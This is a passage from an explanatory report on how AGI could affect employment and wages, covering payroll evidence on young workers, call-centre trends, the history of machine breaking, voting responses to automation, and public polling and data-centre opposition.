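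The opponents of a national project seem to have the better case, mainly because oversight requires someone independent of the organisation being watched. Governments could now oversee private developers. In a national project, the government would be inspecting itself, and its courts and legislature would have to get past military secrecy to find out what the project was doing.

Watching several companies also isn't very expensive. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so similar teams at all five leading developers would need only about a dozen people in total. Getting access is harder. METR worked at Anthropic with the company's permission, and the company had the right to redact. A law that gave inspectors their own right to see and report the evidence would do more for oversight than having fewer developers.

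## Would AGI threaten employment, and what do the data show?

People who fear that governments could stop needing their citizens assume that AI will take over most paid work. No earlier technology has done that. About 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, but most of those who left farming found other work. AGI might leave displaced workers no other jobs to move into. The data for 2026 show only small effects on employment so far, mostly among young people looking for their first office job.

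### How automation destroys and creates work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard account of automation. They treat production as a set of tasks, and employers assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When a machine takes over a worker's task, economists call it displacement. But the product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. New tasks also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

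A simple version of the model shows when wages rise and when they fall. Suppose that customers spend a fixed share of their income on each task, and that one machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do. If machines do a share α of all tasks, then

wage = A × (machines per automated task ÷ workers per remaining task)^α

A is the general level of technology, set to 1 here. With four machines per worker and half of the tasks automated, the wage is 2. If half of the remaining tasks are then automated, the same machines cover more tasks while workers are limited to fewer, and the wage falls to 1.24. Investment that raised the number of machines per worker to 7.6 would bring the wage back to 2. New tasks that only people can do would also help, because they lower α, the automated share of tasks.

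### Why AGI could break the pattern

AGI could do any new cognitive task as soon as the task appeared, so new tasks would no longer bring α back down. Keeping the wage at 2 would take 19 machines per worker if 90% of tasks were automated, and about 200 if 99% were. If all tasks were automated, no number of machines would be enough, because workers and machines would be interchangeable and the wage would drop to 1, the return on a machine.

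Two things could soften AGI's effect on employment. AGI covers cognitive tasks, so electricians and nurses would keep much of their work until robots could do it, although displaced office workers would compete for those jobs. Customers may also prefer a human priest, athlete or therapist, but nobody knows how many jobs such preferences could support.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, analyse the race between automation and investment in a richer model. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines learn ever more complex ones. The outcome depends mainly on whether the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity. Korinek's overview, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes these scenarios among others:

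| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit | never | can keep rising if investment keeps up |
| Baseline AGI | limited | within 20 years | collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | limited, with fewer very complex tasks | within 5 years | collapse sooner |

Wages can also fall without AGI if automation spreads faster than investment. Korinek and Suh find that the fall could be worse if growth depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land. But workers could share in the gains if AI also speeds up innovation. The AI industry's spending adds to both automation and investment, since training runs let machines take over more tasks and data centres add to the stock of machines.

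The business-as-usual scenario describes the past two centuries well, but it depends on people always being able to do some work that machines cannot. AGI, as defined here, would leave no such cognitive work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether and when AGI will arrive, and much less about how it would affect wages if it could do everything people do at low cost.

### Why wages might survive when labour's share does not

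The weak point in that prediction is its assumption of low cost. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work but that compute is limited. He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because the compute is more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that much of today's work "may not be essential for future growth and may ...".

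In this world a worker's pay approaches the value of the compute needed to replace them, because an employer would not pay a person more than the AI costs, or use AI where a person is cheaper. As a rough illustration, suppose that reproducing a person's work takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain. At $2 per chip-hour, four H100 chips running at a quarter of their peak would supply that for about $8 an hour. Average US hourly earnings were $38.10 in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

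The $8 wage is not a forecast, because serious estimates of the brain's computation range from a hundredth to a hundred times the figure used here. That range would put the wage anywhere from eight cents to $800. Chips that could replace professionals would also rent for far more than $2 an hour while they were scarce, which would support wages. Wages could therefore hold steady or even rise under AGI, but they would depend on the price of compute.

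Labour's share of income falls in either case. If H is the compute needed to reproduce everyone's work and Q is the compute the economy has, a simplified version of Restrepo's result is

labour's share = H ÷ (H + Q)

On the assumptions above, the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could replace about four million people. The world has roughly 900 times as many workers, 3.6 billion. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it could replace that many people after about seven years, and labour's share of income would then be one half. With ten times that much compute, labour's share would be 9%. It would approach zero as compute kept growing, even if every worker earned as much as before, because nearly all the additional income would go to the owners of compute.

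Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that these predictions are about a world with abundant computing resources. Until then, a shortage of chips would protect many jobs that AI could technically do. The seven-year figure also depends on the industry sustaining a growth rate it probably cannot afford.

### What the official figures show

US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, low by historical standards. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell because 178,000 people left the labour force. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. Unemployment would once have risen at that pace, but the economist Dean Baker points out that the country needs fewer new jobs now that it has almost no net immigration.

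The labour market is weak, but AI is not clearly the cause. CBS News (2026), in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Of the private industries that Xinhua lists, transport and warehousing lost the most jobs, but one would expect chatbots to displace more workers elsewhere.

Employers blame AI for a growing share of layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, 142,393 since January and 214,218 since the firm began counting them in 2023. AI accounted for 28% of all cuts announced in November and 21% of those announced in 2026. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years,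 report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger noted that technology companies had cited AI for some time and that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing it too.

The cuts attributed to AI in 2026 come to 0.08% of a labour force of about 172 million. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510. The reasons employers give for cuts are poor evidence. A company that has hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that is replacing staff with AI may prefer to keep quiet about it. Some of the cuts are also planned for later years. Procter & Gamble, for instance, wants to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

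### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do, and compares employment in these groups by age.

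From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed group grew about 4%.

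The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them, such as writing finished code. Where people mostly used AI as an aid, employment of young workers held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at replacing textbook knowledge, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, and less good at replacing what people learn on the job.

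Base pay hardly changed, even though the models of Korinek, Suh and Restrepo predict effects on wages. The simplest explanation is that employers are slow to cut pay, so a fall in demand for workers appears first in hiring. Bonuses and shares may also have fallen, but the data don't include them.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and just as technology companies ended a hiring spree that had begun in the pandemic. Higher rates or the end of that spree could explain a fall in hiring that looks like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Employment of young workers had grown 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group. When they allowed for each occupation's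 sensitivity to interest rates, the gap was 17.8 points. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also made little difference.

The interest-rate test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly captures goods-producing industries. It may therefore miss how higher rates affected office work. A better argument, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also discussed in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), is that the gap kept widening for years after rates had peaked.

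Overhiring explains part of the decline. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, where a correction for overhiring should have stopped.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the gap halved to about 9 points and was only marginally significant. The pandemic may have left graduates with weaker skills. But AI may also be replacing the skills universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Remote work, another possible explanation, made little difference in the ADP data, but other researchers who used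 online profiles and job advertisements found that it explained much of the pattern.

The most serious doubt concerns the sample, because ADP's clients in the study are mostly larger firms with many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data. It was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. Both gaps have the same direction, but the national one could easily be due to chance.

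Comparing white-collar employment with its past trend suggests a larger effect. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name interest rates and overhiring as other possible causes. A comparison with an old trend cannot separate these from AI, so it does not show how much of the shortfall AI caused.

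### Why Denmark looks different

In Denmark, AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, and linked their answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours between people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, even for intensive users and early-career jobs.

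Most Danish employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, and workers reported being more productive and having new tasks. This is roughly what the task model predicts for a technology that helps with many tasks but fully automates few jobs.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish records are better than ADP's, since they cover the actual earnings of a representative group, and the study compares users with non-users directly. But they end in December 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work on their own, and the American national survey also shows little effect up to 2024. Because the Danish study follows people who already have jobs, it can also miss graduates whom nobody hired, although its comparison of workplaces should pick up some of that effect. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not displace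 many workers, but it provides little evidence about the AI of 2026.

### Call centres

Customer service is an obvious place to look for displacement because it consists largely of conversation, often follows a script and is easy to measure. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and is getting faster.

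In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only about 11% of workers who leave for another occupation move up to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, software or data. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The industry's continued growth in the Philippines, one of the largest providers of such services, seems to contradict this. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts this growth with Sam Altman's prediction that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in 2025. That figure includes back-office work such as accounting as well as call centres, which explains some of the difference.

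AI may also be moving work to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that hiring people in other countries becomes easier when language is less of a barrier. If a company can use AI to help staff in Manila with English, it has less reason to pay for a call centre in Ohio. Employment can then rise in the Philippines while it falls in rich countries and in the world as a whole. That rise would last only as long as a Filipino worker with AI remains cheaper or better than AI alone.

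### How much job loss AI has caused

The payroll data imply a shortfall of at most roughly 1.5 million jobs among Americans aged 22 to 25, or 0.9% of the labour force. This estimate applies the 19% shortfall in exposed occupations to the roughly 13 million workers in this age group, assuming that 57% were in those occupations at the start, as in the ADP sample. It is a ceiling because the sample has too many exposed jobs and some of the young people affected found work in other occupations. The national survey's 2.2-point gap would imply a shortfall of about 160,000 jobs, an estimate that is not statistically different from zero.

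By December 2026, AI had probably reduced US employment by between 100,000 and one million jobs, mostly because employers hired fewer young people. The lower end of that range is easier to defend. AI probably caused at least part of the decline, since the decline has kept growing and is largest where people use AI to do their work for them, but no study has shown how much.

AGI would affect far more workers than AI has so far. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs need no physical presence, so AGI could do nearly all of their tasks. At current employment that is about 61 million jobs, roughly forty times the upper bound on the number affected so far. They include the jobs of experienced workers, whom AI has barely affected. Not all 61 million people would lose their jobs, because prices, wages and the supply of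 chips would adjust, but most would have to compete with AGI.

### When AI might match professionals

Forecasts of when this could happen differ by decades. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The shortfall among young workers grew by about four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would reach roughly 36% by mid-2030, so the effect would have to accelerate, though not implausibly, for Amodei's prediction to come true. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave a range of five to twenty years for AGI, which Korinek used for the two AGI scenarios.

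In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The panel's standard is very demanding. An AI that matched the average accountant but not the best tenth would not meet it, nor would one that mastered every occupation except one. Employers would start replacing people long before AI met that standard, wherever it was good enough and cheaper. Even if the panel is right about 2050, much of the displacement could come in the 2030s, when the graduates now struggling to find a first job will still be of working age.

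## When do threatened workers resist a technology?

Some workers who lose work to a machine attack it or campaign to keep it out. Others vote for a party that promises radical change, even if that party blames immigrants or foreign trade for their losses. Others accept the machine and demand compensation, such as benefits, retraining or guaranteed pay. Which response workers choose matters to companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A campaign against data centres could stop their plans, and a higher tax to fund compensation would reduce their profits, but a vote for tighter borders might not affect them.

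People often want more than one of these things. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, cites surveys in which citizens ask for slower change, regulation and job protection as well as income support. Workers can also trade one demand for another. In 1960, US West Coast dockworkers, who had long restricted the use of machinery, accepted it in return for a fund of about $5 million a year that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

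### Machine breaking in England

The best-known machine breakers were the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed knitting frames and other machines between 1811 and 1813. They had good reason to be angry. Output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%, even though people worked about 20% longer (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018, *Political machinery*). But the government considered machinery essential to British trade. It sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, and Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death.

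Farm workers started a larger wave of unrest in August 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine breaking in 45 counties. They became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the fictitious name signed on many of the threatening letters.

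*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines whether threshing machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

This gap alone does not prove that machines caused riots. For instance, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make the effect look too small. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Clay had no clear relation to cereal farming in general or to unrest before 1830. If it affected the riots only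 through the machines, this comparison shows the machines' effect on the riots.

In the simple comparison, each additional recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. Much of the difference probably arises because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, 6.5 riots per recorded machine is equivalent to about 0.7 per real machine.

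Even so, the higher estimate can't be taken literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. At 6.5 riots per machine, the machines would have caused about 0.40 riots per parish, more than took place. At the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, they would account for about 60% of the riots, and in the simple comparison for only about 7%. Caprettini and Voth make a strong case that the machines contributed to the unrest, but how much they contributed remains very uncertain. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also played a part.

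The army put down the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. The authorities executed 19 of them and transported nearly 500 other rioters to Australia. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argued in 2015 that the riots nonetheless helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but this result is missing from the abstract and conclusions of the published version.

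### Why losing power matters more than losing income

English labourers had a strong motive to stop the threshing machine but no vote, and the landowners who dominated Parliament profited from it. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) builds a general theory on this kind of mismatch between motive and power. It argues that a group that loses only income is unlikely to block a technology, because a weak group can't and a powerful one does better to allow the technology and tax the people who gain from it. A powerful group has reason to block a technology when it expects to lose its power as well, because it could then no longer collect the tax.

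Their later model, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), concerns rulers who fear that innovation will help their opponents replace them. The 2006 version calls this the "political replacement effect". In simplified form, rulers block a technology if

(p − q) × V > G

Here p is their chance of staying in power if they block the technology, and q is their chance if they allow it. V is the value of staying in power, and G is what they would gain from the technology. The table uses invented numbers, with V set to 10 and G to 1.

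| Position of the rulers | p | q | (p − q) × V | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 95% | 0.4 | allow |
| Facing strong rivals | 50% | 45% | 0.5 | allow |
| Facing weak rivals whom the technology would strengthen | 90% | 50% | 4 | block |

Rulers are most likely to block change when they are neither entrenched nor facing strong rivals, because entrenched rulers have little to fear from change and those with strong rivals gain little by preventing it. A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. Acemoglu and Robinson use this model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held their countries back. Emperor Francis I of Austria reportedly opposed a railway because it might bring revolution into the country.

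The theory fits these cases well, but there are few of them, and the countries differed in many other ways. The theory also implies that even workers without a vote can stop a technology if they frighten their rulers enough. Frey and colleagues point out that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often banned labour-saving machines because they feared unrest.

### Votes that blame something else

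In a democracy, workers can punish their rulers without breaking anything, but their votes may have little to do with the machine that displaced them. Donald Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 presidential campaign, as Frey and colleagues note, yet did better in places where employers had installed more robots. They measured each area's exposure like this:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national rise in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry)

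Across 3,108 US counties, one more robot per 1,000 workers between 2011 and 2015 was associated with a rise of 2.0 percentage points in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016. The figure fell to 0.5 points when Frey and colleagues adjusted for education, ethnicity, Chinese imports and other factors, and compared only counties in the same state. They preferred an estimate of 1.3 points, which uses the location of industries in 1980 so that recent local troubles do not distort the result.

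They then asked what would have happened if exposure had grown 95% less. On their preferred estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and taken the Electoral College by 278 votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, and without its 20 electoral votes Trump would still have won. With the 0.5-point estimate, the same calculation changes the result only in Michigan. The link between robots and votes is fairly convincing, but the claim that robots decided the election depends on that tiny margin in Pennsylvania.

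*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found a stronger pattern in Western Europe. It estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that similar people held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country adopted robots. According to a summary by Bocconi University, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. Average support for such parties was about 5%. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration and fear of losing status, so it does not simply reflect where people with such views work.

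One reason displaced workers choose these parties over ones that promise more generous benefits may be that they don't know what displaced them. Nicole Wu argued in *Misattributed blame* (2022) that workers threatened by automation often blame globalisation and so demand policies that do little for them. A foreign factory or an immigrant may be easier to picture as a rival than a slow change in how a company organises its work.

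Another reason is that benefits replace only part of what a job provides. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of the workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. The rest cared most about purpose, company or status, and they reacted more strongly when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. They were then especially likely to believe that the political system was rigged. The survey cannot show which belief came first, since people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

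### Warnings about AI change few minds

Misplaced blame may not be the main problem, because better information did not help in three experiments by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. They also did not become more willing to support policies that would prepare workers for automation, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

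Zhang and Anil Menon later repeated the exercise for AI. They told some of 2,440 US adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, and others that it would in 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the warnings overall made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but nearer dates generally had no greater effect than distant ones. The warnings did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining.

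A larger experiment found bigger shifts in opinion but no more willingness to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. Of those who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

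The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. It did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them about 3 points less willing. Around 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Just over half of those signatures went to a petition that asked the government both to promote AI and to protect workers. When the researchers resurveyed some participants about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared.

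Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have had good reason to keep quiet about AI. That was a fair reading in 2024, but the experiments only measure how people react to a few paragraphs of text, which is very different from losing a job. They also predate AI agents that can do a day's work on their own. Menon and Zhang ran their survey in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

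Seeing AI do one's own work seems to matter more than reading about it. In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli, Colantone, Stanig and Aina Gallego showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. One would expect the opposite if people mainly wanted insurance against losing their income.

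Workers who use AI on the job see a greater risk of losing that job to it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that US workers on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Those who used AI at work put it at 25%, and the estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher for every additional ten hours of weekly use. The study found no significant effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements, so fear has grown well ahead of measurable losses.

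Trying AI does not always make people more afraid of it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Using it made them like it more and increased their support for progressive social policies, but did not increase their sense of risk. The kind of task may explain the difference. Hartley and colleagues found that more fearful users relied on AI more for work such as programming and mathematics, while less fearful users relied on it more for writing. Workers may be more likely to see AI as a replacement when it does the main part of their job than when it saves them time on emails.

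### Four conditions for resistance

Labourers rioted over threshing machines in 1830, whereas people have responded to robots mostly by changing how they vote. This is partly because the labourers could not vote.

| Condition | Threshing machines, 1830 | Industrial robots, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cause | a machine in a local farmer's barn | one cause among several, including trade |
| Concentrated losses | much of a village's winter income | certain factory regions |
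| Organised victims | neighbours who worked together | unions in long decline |
| Few alternatives | few, except near industrial towns | mostly lower-paid service work |

AI's effects are still hard for workers to see, because employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff. A graduate who gets no reply to an application cannot tell whether the reason is AI, interest rates or a better candidate. If companies used AGI to replace experienced workers, the cause would be much easier to identify than it is with robots, because a few famous companies would sell the technology and some of their chief executives have predicted the job losses.

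Losses from AGI would be less concentrated. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. AGI could threaten tens of millions of American workers, each of whom could lose most of their income, so they would fit neither description.

Whether threatened workers can resist AI depends largely on how many lose their jobs at once. If AI replaced translators one year and accountants the next, each group would be a small minority with little chance of outvoting everyone else, who would enjoy cheaper services. If a third of all workers lost their jobs within a few years, they and their families could decide elections even without an organisation.

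Office workers are poorly organised. Only about a tenth of US workers belong to a union, and most of the threatened occupations have no tradition of striking. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspected that the decline of unions helps explain why anger over automation has benefited the right. Without a union to explain the cause and propose a remedy, workers are more likely to accept a politician's account.

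But educated workers have other kinds of influence. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have professional bodies and licensing rules, which can require a human signature whatever a machine can do. Graduates are also more likely to vote, and they draft the laws and write the news. This influence gives them the means to resist AGI, and they have a motive because they could lose both the influence and their salaries. Acemoglu and Robinson consider both means and motive necessary for blocking a technology, and English farm labourers had only the motive.

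Two things weaken this comparison. The owners of AI companies are powerful too, and would gain from AGI. Competition with China also works like the foreign threat in the model, because American officials who might otherwise side with threatened professionals could decide against restricting AI for fear of falling behind.

AGI meets the last condition, a lack of alternatives, more completely than any earlier technology, since displaced office workers would have no other cognitive work to move into. In the half of English parishes closest to manufacturing towns, machines were linked to riots only about a third as strongly as in the other half, presumably because workers could leave for the towns. Caprettini and Voth regard this comparison as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for it. The pattern fits the twentieth-century United States, where telephone operators and railway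 telegraphers lost their jobs with little revolt because industry offered most workers better ones.

Workers have the most bargaining power before AI can replace them, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. But at that stage most of them have not lost anything yet, and the experiments suggest that worry about the future seldom leads to action. Workers could still vote after they lost the power to strike, but they would have to use their votes before governments came to depend more on AI companies than on voters.

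### How far the past can guide us

A technology can cause unrest without displacing huge numbers of people. In parishes with threshing machines, winter unemployment was 7.6%, compared with 5.5% elsewhere. This gap contributed to the largest wave of unrest in English history because it affected people who were already poor and had few other sources of income. The relationship between machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals.

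Caprettini and Voth also explain why such unrest has been rare since. Threshing machines spread quickly through the largest occupation in most counties and created no new skilled jobs for the workers they replaced. Most later technologies displaced smaller groups more gradually and created skilled work elsewhere. In these respects, AGI would resemble the threshing machine more than the industrial robot. England had a welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, but it was under growing strain. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth argued that unrest becomes much more likely when governments fail to support the people who lose most.

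The size of the reaction is much harder to predict. All the statistical studies compare more exposed people or places with less exposed ones, so they cannot measure a reaction that the whole country shares. If AGI threatened almost every office at once, there would be no unaffected region to compare with. The data also cover only a small range of exposure. The average American area gained 0.8 robots per 1,000 workers in the years Frey and colleagues studied, and their results don't indicate how people would vote if a third of all jobs were at risk.

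Workers would probably resist AGI more strongly than robots, because they would have fewer other jobs to move to and the most threatened group would have more political influence. It is less clear that they would direct their resistance at AI. Workers are more likely to demand limits on the technology if they can see that it replaced them and have an organisation that says so. Without either, many may again vote against immigration or trade while data centres continue to grow.

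## What opposition has AI met so far?

Most of the organised opposition to AI in the United States concerns data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them, and the industry lost all but one. The campaigns dealt mainly with electricity bills, water, noise and land, and much less with AGI or jobs. Yet Americans most often name job loss when pollsters ask what they fear about AI.

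### What Americans tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and most of the others felt both equally. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

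In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of Americans shared it. Cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI too much to think for themselves, worried 56%. But 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI, though it is unlikely to have wanted these results.

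Americans also have little confidence in the companies. In a May 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 31% trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly. In another Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That support is probably weaker than it appears, because respondents weren't told what they might lose from the delay.

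The public expects less of AI than its developers do. Anthropic polled its staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the comparison in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Most people who oppose AI today are therefore reacting to something more modest than the AGI its developers expect.

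Opposition to data centres near people's homes is broad. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that 59% of Americans oppose having one in their community. In November 2026, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reported big majorities against them in its exit polls. A Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026 found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which would cover many sites that most of them would never see. This suggests that the opposition goes beyond the common objection to large buildings near one's own home.

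### How a data centre can raise household bills

A household's electricity bill pays for fuel, for the grid, and for power plants that stand ready for the hours of highest demand. Much of this cost is fixed, and utilities spread it over all the electricity they sell:

fixed charge per kilowatt-hour = yearly fixed costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold

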